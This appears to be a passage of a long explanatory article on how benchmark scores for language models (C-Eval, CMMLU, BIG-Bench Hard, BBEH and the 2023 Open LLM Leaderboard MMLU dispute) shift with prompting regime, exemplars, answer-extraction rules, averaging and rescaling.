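Eight of the subjects, with about 1,600 questions, also form a separate benchmark called C-Eval Hard. They are advanced mathematics, discrete mathematics, probability and statistics, college physics and chemistry, and high school mathematics, physics and chemistry.

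### The same questions in three regimes

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models. The results for four of them, averaged over the 52 subjects of the test split, were:

| Model | Zero-shot, answer-only | Five-shot, answer-only | Five-shot, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.4% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| ChatGPT | 51.0% | 54.4% | 50.0% |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.7% | 38.8% | 30.3% |
| GLM-130B | 44.0% | 40.3% | 28.8% |

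GPT-4 and ChatGPT are instruction-tuned models from OpenAI. LLaMA-65B is a base model from Meta, trained mostly on English. GLM-130B is a Chinese-English model from Tsinghua University whose pretraining included some instruction data. GLM-130B scored 9.3 points higher than LLaMA-65B zero-shot and 1.5 points higher with five exemplars, but 1.5 points lower with chain-of-thought.

The prompting regime also affects what one would conclude about the models' knowledge. Zero-shot, GLM-130B trailed ChatGPT by 12.3 points in science and engineering subjects but by only 1.1 in the humanities. Huang and colleagues inferred that a model trained on more Chinese text might match or beat ChatGPT on Chinese knowledge while still lagging in reasoning. But the humanities gap grew to 7.6 points with five examples and 16.9 with chain-of-thought prompting. GLM-130B had the same stored facts in all three runs,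 so much of the larger gap must come from how well each model handled the prompt.

The paper's headline score depends on the prompting regime. The May 2023 version gives GPT-4's answer-only accuracy as 68.7%, measured five-shot, and the later conference version gives 66.4%, measured zero-shot. In the May version, Huang and colleagues reported only five-shot results, arguing that examples bring out the abilities of base models that can't yet follow instructions, and that developers mostly ran MMLU five-shot. The same switch lowered the headline score for C-Eval Hard from 54.9% to 53.3%.

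### Why examples lowered some scores

Adding five exemplars to the prompt raised the answer-only scores of six models and lowered those of the other five. Bloomz-mt, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, fell furthest, from 44.3% to 39.0%. Scores also fell for GLM-130B and three smaller Chinese-oriented models, ChatGLM-6B, MOSS and Chinese-Alpaca-13B. All five had received some form of instruction tuning. Huang and colleagues suggest that the tuning data contained few or no prompts with solved examples, so the models became better at following a bare instruction and worse at learning from examples.

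They did not test this explanation, but two of their models make a useful comparison. Chinese-Alpaca-13B is Chinese-LLaMA-13B with instruction tuning added. The tuned model scored slightly higher zero-shot, at 30.9% compared with 29.6%. With five exemplars, it fell to 26.7%, close to guessing, while the untuned model rose to 33.3%. A developer checking whether the tuning had helped would reach opposite conclusions under the two regimes.

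Instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect. GPT-4, ChatGPT and two of Anthropic's Claude models were also instruction-tuned, but gained between 2.3 and 5.3 points from the exemplars. By 2024 the problem seems to have eased in open models too. In *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation*, Cui and Yao (2024) ran three base models and three instruction-tuned ones on the C-Eval test. All six did better with exemplars, but the base models gained more (3.6 to 6.0 points) than the tuned models (1.4 to 2.0). Tuning therefore looks more valuable in a zero-shot comparison. For example, Chinese-Mixtral-Instruct led its base model by 6.9 points zero-shot and by 2.4 with exemplars.

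### Why written reasoning rarely raised the average

No model gained more than 0.1 points overall when its five exemplars included reasoning. Two of the 11 models, Bloomz-mt and Chinese-Alpaca-13B, have no chain-of-thought score because they failed to answer many of the questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the results were poor because many subjects need little reasoning, so extra steps may only add errors, and because some models had never been trained on written reasoning and couldn't use it well. They note that PaLM had a similar loss on MMLU.

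The first reason can't account for the largest losses. If it did, chain-of-thought should have helped on C-Eval Hard, where most questions need calculation. Instead, ChatGPT's score there fell from 41.4% to 35.0%, LLaMA-65B's from 31.7% to 21.4%, and Chinese-LLaMA-13B's from 27.3% to 15.4%. The last two scores are below chance, probably because many of the replies contained no usable answer.

The May version includes MiniMax, a commercial model whose interface withdrew any output it classed as sensitive, such as text with politicians' names. The interface returned answer letters but often withdrew written reasoning about history or politics, so Huang and colleagues could report MiniMax's chain-of-thought score only for science and engineering.

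GPT-4 did improve in some subjects, rising from 50.6% to 60.2% in college physics and from 53.6% to 62.0% in probability and statistics. Its average on C-Eval Hard rose from 54.9% to 56.8%. But college physics has only 176 test questions, so its 9.6-point gain amounts to 17 questions. GPT-4 lost about as much in middle school chemistry, falling from 81.1% to 71.4%. Across 52 subjects of this size, chance could easily produce a few swings of nearly ten points. The gain on C-Eval Hard is about one standard error if the two runs are treated as independent, and scores fell in three of its eight subjects.

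GPT-4 improved in four of the five mathematics subjects and did worse in both law subjects and both politics subjects. This fits the later finding on MMLU that written reasoning helps mainly with calculation.

Accuracy scores also give credit for correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. In a sample reply printed in the paper, the model was told that the memory cell at address 2500H contains 3500H and was asked for the operand at that address. The answer is 3500H, but the model derived an irrelevant "instruction address" of 1000H, added it to 2500H and arrived at 3500H by accident.

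### What "five-shot" and "correct" meant in practice

Some of the "five-shot" chain-of-thought results used fewer than five exemplars, because Huang and colleagues reduced the number when five exemplars with explanations were too long for a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). They don't list these cases, but prompt lengths from EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit that also uses five exemplars with explanations, suggest where they occurred. According to its *C-Eval* page, the prompt averages 1,644 characters over all subjects, but 6,272 in advanced mathematics and 4,700 in probability and statistics.

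Chinese text also takes more tokens in models designed for English. Cui and Yao found that Llama 2's tokeniser split a collection of Chinese Wikipedia articles into 1.43 billion tokens, while a version with added Chinese vocabulary split it into 0.80 billion. Models designed for English were therefore the most likely to lose exemplars, and they probably lost them in mathematics, where the worked steps should have been most useful.

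Huang and colleagues used regular expressions to extract the chosen letter from each reply. They published no zero-shot chain-of-thought results because, without exemplars, the replies followed no fixed pattern and the regular expressions often failed to find an answer. The results therefore don't separate the effect of written reasoning from the effect of exemplars that contain it.

C-Eval reports that answer extraction worked in nearly all cases under the three published regimes. The results for ChatGLM-6B cast some doubt on this. Its five-shot, answer-only scores were 3.4% in middle school mathematics and 3.5% in advanced mathematics, far below what choosing letters at random would give. The paper cites this model's rise in middle school physics from 20.2% to 41.0% as an example of a benefit from chain-of-thought, but the starting score is below chance. The subject scores average 23.2%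 across the 20 science and engineering subjects, whereas the paper's summary table gives 30.4%, so the two probably come from different runs or extraction rules.

For base models that don't follow the answer format, C-Eval's instructions for users recommend comparing the probabilities of the four letters instead, as the original MMLU code does. This rule doesn't work with chain-of-thought, where the next token begins an explanation. A base model's answer-only and chain-of-thought scores may therefore come from different rules.

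An extraction rule can even reduce a score to zero. Cui and Yao's Chinese-Mixtral scored 0% on the mathematics set GSM8K, while the model they built it from scored 57.6%. The rule extracted the answer after a particular marker, which Chinese-Mixtral never wrote. After instruction tuning, it scored 55.7%.

The order of the options affected total scores much less on C-Eval. Huang and colleagues shuffled the options of every question in five ways and ran three models on each version. The overall scores had a standard deviation of less than one point. Individual answers may still have changed, since gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

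### Contamination and the hidden answers

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include questions from the test, as may have happened with MMLU. Besides inflating the score, it can make the model worse at unrelated tasks, as it did in earlier work cited by *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024).

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the risk that models had seen the questions in training by using mock exams and small local exams. They avoided national exams such as the gaokao, China's college entrance exam, because many websites reproduce the questions. Most of the exams they used were in PDF or Word files, which are less likely than plain web pages to end up in training data in a usable form.

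They also kept the answers to the test split private. Developers upload their model's answers to the C-Eval website, which returns the overall accuracy and a score for each subject. Each user can submit up to five times a day.

Hiding the answers prevents developers from training directly on the official key, but this protection is only partial. Anyone can download the questions, and a strong model could now produce a nearly complete key by answering most of them correctly. The original exam papers may also be online with their solutions. Even without seeing any answers, a developer who submits several versions of a model and keeps the best one is gradually fitting it to the test.

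Later projects replace the questions instead. *CLEVA*, a platform for evaluating Chinese models, uses a different subset of its data in each round, and *C2LEVA* (2025) describes a Chinese and English benchmark that renews its test data automatically. This makes memorisation less useful, but scores from different rounds are comparable only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

### What the validation split leaves out

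Many published C-Eval scores come from the validation split, whose answers are public, so developers can score a model without uploading anything. This split is the default in EvalScope and the only one that C-Eval's instructions for LM Evaluation Harness cover.

The most obvious drawback of using the validation split is lower precision. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.2 points on the 1,346 validation questions and 0.4 on the 12,342 test questions. Scores for single subjects are almost meaningless, because a typical subject has about 26 validation questions and middle school geography has only 12. The answers are also available to anyone training a model, and the split is intended for tuning, so a developer may have chosen settings that suit it.

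Huang and colleagues considered the validation average a good guide to the test average, and for GPT-4 the two were close (66.7% and 66.4% zero-shot). But ChatGPT was 0.5 points ahead of Claude-v1.3 on the zero-shot test and 1.3 points behind it on the validation split. In Cui and Yao's results, all six models scored higher on the validation split in both regimes, by 1.1 to 5.1 points:

| Model, five-shot | Validation | Test |
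|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 54.6% | 50.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 54.0% | 50.7% |
| Chinese-Mixtral | 54.2% | 49.1% |
| Chinese-Mixtral-Instruct | 55.0% | 51.5% |

Slightly easier validation questions would raise every model's score, and most of the 2023 models did score a little higher on the validation set than on the test set. The larger gaps could reflect contamination, but the scores alone can't confirm it. In either case, the same model's validation score in one report and test score in another can differ by several points.

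### CMMLU

CMMLU, also from 2023, is a similar Chinese exam with about 11,500 questions on 67 topics. Its answers are public, so developers can score the whole test themselves, but it lacks the partial protection that C-Eval gets from hiding its answer key.

Cui and Yao ran the same six models on CMMLU, where the prompting regime also affected the results. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct beat the base model by 3.9 points zero-shot, but both scored 51.6% with five exemplars. The tuning apparently made the model better at answering questions without exemplars but added no Chinese knowledge measurable on this exam.

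### Scores in 2025 and 2026

C-Eval no longer separates the strongest models well. *OpenCompass* (2026), a paper on the toolkit of that name, compares leading models on six general benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro but not C-Eval. Developers still report C-Eval scores, especially for base models and small models. The figures below come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and LLM Reference's *C-Eval* page, which collects scores from developers' own reports.

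| Model | Developer | Reported regime | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek | reasoning model, exact match | 92.8% |
| Hy4 flash Base | Tencent | five-shot | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 Base | DeepSeek | five-shot | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | thinking | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Alibaba | non-thinking | 46.4% |

The smallest of these models, with 0.8 billion parameters, scores higher than GLM-130B did in any regime in 2023. Better training probably explains much of this, but the questions have also been public for more than three years. The gap is hard to explain further from the reports, because LLM Reference lists no toolkit for any of its 19 entries and identifies the split for only three.

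Only part of the 2023 finding on chain-of-thought seems to hold for reasoning models. Chain-of-thought no longer causes heavy losses, because these models are trained to finish their reasoning and give an answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the V3 base model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and R1-Zero scores 2.7 points higher than the base model. That difference combines the effects of thinking, further training and a new prompt, so it doesn't show how much thinking contributed.

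A fairer test would run one model with thinking switched on and off. Qwen3 models allow this, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains. To switch thinking off, the software inserts an empty thinking block at the start of the reply, and the model has learned to answer directly after such a block. Both modes use the same parameters, so if the prompt and scoring rule also stay the same, any consistent difference in accuracy comes from the thinking.

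The other part of the finding, that written reasoning adds little on questions of fact, has some support from recent work. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that models with thinking did better on Arabic coding tasks but showed no similar gains on legal and medical questions. It compared different models, though, so it is weaker evidence than the MMLU experiments of Sprague and colleagues, who tested each model with and without written reasoning.

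## BIG-Bench Hard: tasks on which written reasoning changes the score

Written reasoning often adds 15 points or more to a score on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), compared with a few points on a typical MMLU score and, in 2023, almost nothing on C-Eval. BBH takes its questions from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. About half of the BBH tasks can be solved by following an algorithm and need hardly any facts from outside the question.

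### Selecting the tasks

*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists the rules used to select BBH's tasks from BIG-bench. BBH excludes tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no scores from human raters, and includes only tasks with multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. It also excludes every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater, which leaves 23 tasks.

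BBH has up to 250 questions per task and 6,511 in total, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Some papers, such as *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, divide the same 6,511 questions into 27 tasks instead of 23. They count the three-, five- and seven-object versions of logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects as separate tasks. As a result, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects together make up 22% of an average over 27 tasks, but only 9% of an average over 23.

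The rule about human raters probably favoured tasks on which written reasoning helps. Models had failed these tasks when asked for the answer directly, and one reason models fail a task is that it takes several steps. The human threshold also varied by task. The average rater scored 68% over the whole benchmark but only 10% on multi-step arithmetic, where the best rater scored 25%.

### Two tasks and their exemplars

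Each task has three exemplars with reasoning written by people. The prompt contains a short description of the task, then the three exemplars, then the test question.

Tracking shuffled objects is one of the 11 algorithmic tasks. An exemplar with invented names could look like this:

```
Ann has a red ball, Ben a blue ball and Cem a green ball.
Ann and Ben swap. Then Ben and Cem swap. Then Ann and Ben swap.
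Which ball does Ben have at the end?
(A) red (B) blue (C) green
Let's think step by step.
Start: Ann red, Ben blue, Cem green.
After swap 1: Ann blue, Ben red, Cem green.
After swap 2: Ann blue, Ben green, Cem red.
After swap 3: Ann green, Ben blue, Cem red.
So the answer is (B).
```

Everything the model needs is in the question. Sports understanding, one of the 12 language tasks, also requires stored facts:

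```
Is this sentence plausible? "Lionel Messi hit a home run."
Let's think step by step.
Lionel Messi is a soccer player. Home runs are part of baseball.
So the answer is no.
```

BBH is scored by extracting an answer from the text a model generates. LM Evaluation Harness looked for the words "So the answer is" and took what followed. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) found that this rule missed correct answers from some models, which ended with something like "answer: (B)". For multiple-choice tasks, it therefore took the last word of the reply as the answer. *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) instead added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to finish with a fixed phrase.

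### Accuracy with and without written steps

Li, Liang and colleagues ran BBH under several conditions in *Chain of Code* (2023). They mainly used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 because it follows the examples in a prompt more readily than chat models do. To get similar behaviour from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are chat models, they told the models to pretend to be completion models.

| Model | Exemplars | Answer-only | Chain-of-thought | Gain |
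|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | three | 55% | 72% | +17 |
| PaLM 2-S*, code version | three | 49% | 61% | +12 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | three | 47% | 73% | +26 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | none | 51% | 56% | +5 |
| GPT-4 | three | 69% | 88% | +19 |
| GPT-4 | none | 70% | 78% | +8 |

The two chat models' answer-only scores were slightly lower with bare-answer exemplars than with no exemplars. Exemplars with reasoning raised their chain-of-thought scores by 17 and 10 points. GPT-4's BBH score therefore ranges from 69% to 88% depending on the prompt, and the average human rater scores just below that range.

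The effect also depends on the task. These are the results for text-davinci-003 on some of the tasks, with the averages for both groups:

| Task | Chance | Average rater | Answer-only | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of lies (who tells the truth) | 50% | 81% | 54% | 100% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 23% | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| Object counting | 0% | 86% | 30% | 82% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0% | 10% | 0% | 48% |
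| Word sorting | 0% | 63% | 51% | 50% |
| **All 11 algorithmic tasks** | 21% | 64% | 41% | 71% |
| Sports understanding | 50% | 71% | 72% | 96% |
| Date understanding | 17% | 77% | 61% | 84% |
| Movie recommendation | 25% | 61% | 85% | 81% |
| Ruin names (funny edits of names) | 25% | 78% | 76% | 70% |
| **All 12 language tasks** | 30% | 71% | 67% | 74% |

On Web of Lies and Tracking Shuffled Objects, the model scored close to chance when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning first. A reader who saw only those scores would conclude that it could not do these tasks.

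The 7-point gain on the language tasks comes entirely from four of them. Sports understanding, date understanding, questions about a table of penguins and questions about coloured objects each gained 20 to 24 points. The other eight tasks lost about 2 points on average, but the standard error on 250 questions is about 3 points, so most of the individual losses could be due to chance.

Three of the four tasks that improved involve looking things up in the question or counting days. The fourth, sports understanding, is more relevant to factual recall because the model has to supply the facts itself. The model had the same stored facts with either prompt, but writing down the athlete's sport and then the sport the action belongs to may have made each easier to retrieve or compare. The worked examples also show that "plausible" means the two sports match, which the model would otherwise have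 to infer from three yes-or-no answers. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Written reasoning didn't help with movie recommendation, where knowledge of films also matters.

Sprague and colleagues gave BBH, without exemplars, to the same 14 models they had tested on MMLU. Chain-of-thought prompting improved the scores of 13 models and raised the average from 50.3% to 65.6%, a gain of 15 points, about five times the gain on MMLU. GPT-4o rose from 64.5% to 84.6%, while the weakest model, Llama 2 7B, lost 2 points.

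The prompting method also changed the ranking. When GPT-4o mini answered directly, it scored 49.7%, below Gemma 2 9B (50.8%), Phi-3 Small (55.1%) and Qwen 2 72B (59.0%). With chain-of-thought, it scored 77.7% and beat all three by 2.6 to 19 points.

### Why the regime matters more than on a test of facts

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it must name Ben's ball immediately, it has to work through all three swaps before producing its first token. Writing down who holds what after each swap gives it more computation, because it produces more tokens. Each written line also becomes part of its input, so it only has to work out one swap at a time.

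A question such as which gas makes up most of the atmosphere usually requires no intermediate results. A model that answers it wrongly without writing out its reasoning may well lack the fact. But a model that fails to track seven swaps this way may still be able to do each one, so an answer-only BBH score is weak evidence of how well a model reasons when it can write. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard nevertheless ran BBH without chain-of-thought.

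Li and colleagues provide further evidence that carrying out the steps is the bottleneck. In their method, the model writes a program, Python runs the lines it can, and the model supplies the results of the rest, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic. With this method, text-davinci-003 rose from 71% to 95% on the algorithmic tasks and reached 100% on multi-step arithmetic, while its average on the language tasks stayed at 74%. Because the model had a tool, these scores aren't comparable with ordinary BBH scores, but they show that it could usually set up the algorithmic problems correctly.

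Li and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped text-davinci-003 but none of the three smaller OpenAI models they tested. Wei and colleagues also found that small models didn't benefit from writing out steps.

### Exemplars with invalid reasoning

If chain-of-thought works because exemplars demonstrate good reasoning, exemplars with bad reasoning should work much less well. Earlier experiments found that they work almost as well, but critics objected that the experiments covered only a few, fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore repeated the test on all the BBH tasks.

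One study compared three prompts: answer-only, chain-of-thought with valid reasoning, and chain-of-thought with invalid reasoning. For the invalid version, the researchers rewrote the reasoning in each exemplar to include false or nonsensical steps but still end in the correct answer. In one exemplar on Boolean expressions, the reasoning dropped a "not" on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives. In another, on dates, the reasoning was that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, today must be 11/12/2018, but the final answer was still the correct date for a year ago. The researchers wrote each exemplar once and didn't tune it.

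The researchers had the resources to test only one model and chose Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code. Codex had the best published BBH results of the models they considered, mostly because chain-of-thought helped it so much on algorithmic tasks. They scored answers by exact match on roughly 200 to 250 questions per task.

Prompts with valid reasoning gave the highest average accuracy, those with invalid reasoning came close behind, and answer-only prompts did worst. The paper plots these averages but doesn't list the numbers. Its chain-of-thought results closely match the published ones for Codex on every task except word sorting, and Cohen and Cohen put the published average at 73.9%. Codex answered almost every question under all three prompts, so missing answers can't explain the low answer-only scores. No prompt was best on every task.

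The team also found errors in the original exemplars for at least three tasks. One arithmetic exemplar changes −41 to −61 halfway through a line, then gives the product of −61 and −3 as 123, which is the correct product for −41. A navigation exemplar has a wrong coordinate, and a web of lies exemplar has a wrong name. BBH's creators confirmed the errors and accepted corrections. Earlier chain-of-thought scores on BBH therefore came from partly faulty prompts, though the errors apparently didn't affect the scores much.

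Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that valid reasoning in the prompt is not the main cause of the improvement. That follows for Codex, but the content of the exemplars may still matter, and Codex itself may have reasoned validly. The experiment scored only final answers, not the steps Codex wrote. The invalid exemplars also kept much useful content. The Boolean one still states the correct order of operations, simplifies the expression piece by piece and ends with the right answer in the right format. A model that learned Boolean logic in training could copy that procedure and do the individual steps correctly.

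Li and colleagues' results suggest that the procedure shown in the exemplars matters. In one experiment, they replaced the three exemplars with ones from other BBH tasks, which show the model that it should reason in writing but not how to approach the task. The gain from chain-of-thought fell from 17 points to 5 for text-davinci-003 and from 26 to 13 for GPT-3.5-turbo. For GPT-4 it fell only from 19 to 14, so the stronger model seems to have needed less instruction.

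Cohen and Cohen similarly argue that exemplars give the model new information by describing a strategy for the task. They rewrote the exemplars as records of a computer program, in which named steps pass results to one another. In sports understanding, for example, one step takes an athlete's name and returns a sport. A Claude Sonnet model averaged 86.4% with these exemplars and 85.5% with ordinary prose, counting only the questions that it didn't refuse or run out of space to answer. Some of the model's wrong answers contained no faulty step, apparently because it had inferred the wrong procedure from the three examples.

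These experiments suggest that the exemplars mainly teach a model which intermediate results to write down, in what order, and how to finish. The model has to supply the logic and the facts itself. A three-shot BBH score therefore also measures how well a model picks up a procedure from examples.

### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

By 2025, leading models scored above 90% on BBH and nearly 100% on many of its tasks. The room for improvement varied by task. In Cohen and Cohen's 2024 results, Claude Sonnet already had perfect scores on web of lies, temporal sequences and tracking shuffled objects, but scored 57.4% on formal fallacies and 53.3% on geometric shapes.

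BBH also has weaknesses that a high score could hide. Random guessing scores about 26% on average and 50% on seven of the tasks. Some questions have shortcuts. For instance, a model can often name a geometric shape by counting the drawing commands in its description instead of working out what they draw. Most questions are also short and take only a few steps.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), released in 2025, replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. The new tasks include long chains of deduction, tracking objects and times through long texts, learning new rules from examples, and recognising humour and sarcasm. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) describes 200 questions per task, except for one task with 120, which makes 4,520 in all. Inspect Evals' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* offers a mini version with 20 questions per task.

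Longer chains of reasoning make a test harder even if no single step is harder. If a model gets each step right with probability $q$, and errors are independent and never corrected, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $q^n$. At 98% per step, the probability of getting every step right is about 90% for 5 steps and 36% for 50.

BBEH also changes how the task scores are averaged. The official score is a harmonic mean of the accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_{23}$:

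$$H = \frac{23}{\sum_{i=1}^{23} 1/a_i}$$

Low scores pull the harmonic mean down sharply, so a model can't get a good score by excelling at some tasks and failing others. For two tasks at 80% and 2%, the ordinary mean is 41% and the harmonic mean is 3.9%. A single zero would make the whole score zero, so the official version first adds one percentage point to each accuracy.

In the first results, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best model specialised in reasoning scored 44.8%. These are different models, so the gap reflects more than the effect of reasoning.

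*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) uses the official average, while *ReSyn* (2026) reports overall accuracy, apparently an ordinary average. In *ReSyn*, a model with about 7 billion parameters scored 14.3% after training on synthetic reasoning problems. Before that training, it did worse than a baseline that always gives each task's most common answer. The 14.3% is probably not on the same scale as the 9.8% scored by the best general-purpose model in 2025.

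Llama 3.1 8B's score in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* depends heavily on how it is averaged. Its ordinary accuracy was 7.9%, but its adjusted harmonic mean was 3.1%. Its pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, was 21.0%. The extraction rule found no answer in 42.9% of its replies, and about 14% of the rest were correct, so the low score reflects unfinished or badly formatted replies as well as weak reasoning.

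Scores have since risen quickly. *SUPERNOVA* (2026) reports about 50% for strong reasoning models such as Gemini and o3. Google reports 74.4% on BBEH for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, its new open-weight model family, which Artificial Analysis (2026) compared with competitors in April, the month *SUPERNOVA* appeared. Google gives 19.3% for the older Gemma 3 27B and 21.9% for the far smaller Gemma 4 E2B. Google's figures are probably ordinary averages too, since 19.3% would otherwise be twice the best general-purpose score of 2025. Gemma 3 27B also answered without thinking, so the 55-point rise to Gemma 4 31B reflects both a better model and a different way of answering.

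## Three toolkits, three MMLU scores: the 2023 Open LLM Leaderboard dispute

In 2023, Meta's base model LLaMA-65B had two MMLU scores about 15 points apart. Meta reported a score between 63% and 64%, while the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, showed 48.8%. Both evaluations used the same questions, the same model parameters and five examples per prompt.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, built the leaderboard to make scores comparable. According to its post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, one of the company's teams had tried to reproduce several published results and found it almost impossible. Developers had released scores without code, or picked the prompts and settings that gave their own models the best chance. The leaderboard instead ran LM Evaluation Harness on every model, with the same questions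 in the same order.

The low score ranked LLaMA-65B below Falcon-40B, a base model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion thread on the leaderboard's website, one user reported that newer harness code gave LLaMA-65B 63.7%, enough to overtake Falcon's instruction-tuned version. Another cited an independent program that gave LLaMA-65B about 63% and Falcon-40B only 49%. A Hugging Face maintainer objected that this program let the models write their answers, whereas the original MMLU code compares probabilities.

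### One exam, three programs

Hugging Face ran eight base models through three programs: the original MMLU code, which Meta had adapted for its paper; Stanford's HELM; and the January 2023 version of LM Evaluation Harness, which had produced the leaderboard's first scores. The prompts looked almost alike, but each program had its own way of reading an answer off the model's output. For the invented tide question, the differences would be:

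| | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line naming the subject | yes | yes, with an extra space | no |
| Label before the question | none | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Label before the options | none | none | "Choices:" |
| The model's answer | most probable of the four letters | most probable next token, whatever it is | most probable full line, such as "A. The Sun and Moon pull along one line" |

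These were the scores:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

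Falcon-40B led by 3.9 points in the harness but came third in the other two programs, behind LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-30B. Falcon-7B was last under the original code and fifth in the harness. The gap between the best and worst models was 19 points in the harness and 38 under the original code.

The harness's rule could mark a model wrong even when the model gave the correct letter the highest probability. The harness scored each option by adding the log-probabilities of its letter and the text that followed. Suppose A is correct, and a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, then copies each token of the option's text from the prompt with a probability of 0.85. If A's text has 12 tokens and B's has 4, the sums are −2.46 for A and −2.26 for B, so the harness picks B. With length normalization, which the harness also supported, it would pick A in this case.

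The three weakest models did better under this rule, scoring 33% to 35% with full lines but within three points of chance when they had to choose a letter. They had probably not learned to match answers to letters, so the text of the options made it easier for them to use what they knew or to exploit clues in the wording.

HELM's rule is stricter than the original one, because a correct letter that is the most probable of all tokens is also the most probable of the four letters. With identical prompts and questions, no model could score higher in HELM. But five of the eight models did score higher, including Falcon-40B by 1.3 points and Falcon-7B by 2.4, so some difference in setup, such as the word "Question:" or the order of the exemplars, must have more than offset the stricter rule.

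### Repairing the harness

Hugging Face decided to keep using a community-maintained toolkit. A contributor called ollmer rewrote the harness's MMLU task to match the original code, and Hugging Face then updated the leaderboard.

Users in the discussion thread instead attributed the low scores to a tokenisation fault that put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. To score a continuation, a toolkit has to split the prompt and the continuation into tokens, and a single space can change the tokens. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating base models, that most tokenisers treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. A toolkit that splits the text wrongly may look up the probability of a token that the model would never produce at that point.

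The new scoring rule and the tokenisation fix came at about the same time, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. The tokenisation fault reportedly affected only LLaMA models, so it may explain part of LLaMA-65B's 15-point deficit, but not why GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B scored 7 to 10 points higher in the old harness than under the original code.

In *MMLU reproducibility issue*, ykoreeda (2023) also reported that averaging the harness's 57 subject scores did not give the leaderboard's MMLU figure. A maintainer replied that the leaderboard displayed exactly that average, after some processing of its own, and closed the thread without finding the cause. Experts still disagree on which average to use. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the harness, consider it correct to average over all questions because the original code does so. Gu and colleagues average over subjects to better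 represent the range of fields, and found that the choice usually makes little difference.

### Scores measured from chance

In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all the leaderboard's benchmarks. Models had reached the human baseline on several of them, and some models had apparently trained on the test questions. GSM8K, one of the old tests, also had a fault that resembled the LLaMA case. The software stopped reading a reply at the first colon, which penalised wordy models. Some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored zero on GSM8K but did fairly well on harder mathematics problems in the new version of the leaderboard.

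The new leaderboard used MMLU-Pro, BBH and four other tests: GPQA (very hard science questions), MuSR (puzzles in long stories), MATH (only its hardest mathematics problems) and IFEval (following formatting instructions).

Version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard scored BBH by likelihood. In the forum thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a researcher posted code that reads the leaderboard's results files. For each BBH task, these files list the answer options and a metric called "acc_norm", which is the model's accuracy when its answer is taken to be the option whose full text is most probable after an adjustment for length. The models wrote no reasoning, so these BBH scores aren't comparable with chain-of-thought scores.

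The second version also changed what a score of zero means. If $s$ is the raw accuracy and $c$ the accuracy expected from random guessing, the displayed score was

$$s' = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

multiplied by 100. Guessing now scores 0 and a perfect paper 100. With four options, this is the same correction for guessing as in the first section, solved for the share of answers the model knows.

Rescaling can reverse a ranking. In an example from Hugging Face, two models take a test with written answers and a test with two options per question. Model A scores 0 and 52, and model B scores 10 and 40, so A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. Chance on the second test is 50, so rescaling changes A's 52 to 4 and B's 40 to 0. B then has the higher average, 5 to 2.

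For benchmarks with several tasks, the leaderboard rescaled each task before averaging. A user's results on MuSR, posted in csabakecskemeti's *How the scores are calculated*, make a good test case:

| MuSR task | Assumed options | Raw score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 2 | 52.8% | 5.6 |
| Object placements | 5 | 30.1% | 12.6 |
| Team allocation | 3 | 22.0% | 0 |
| **Average** | | 35.0% | 6.1 |

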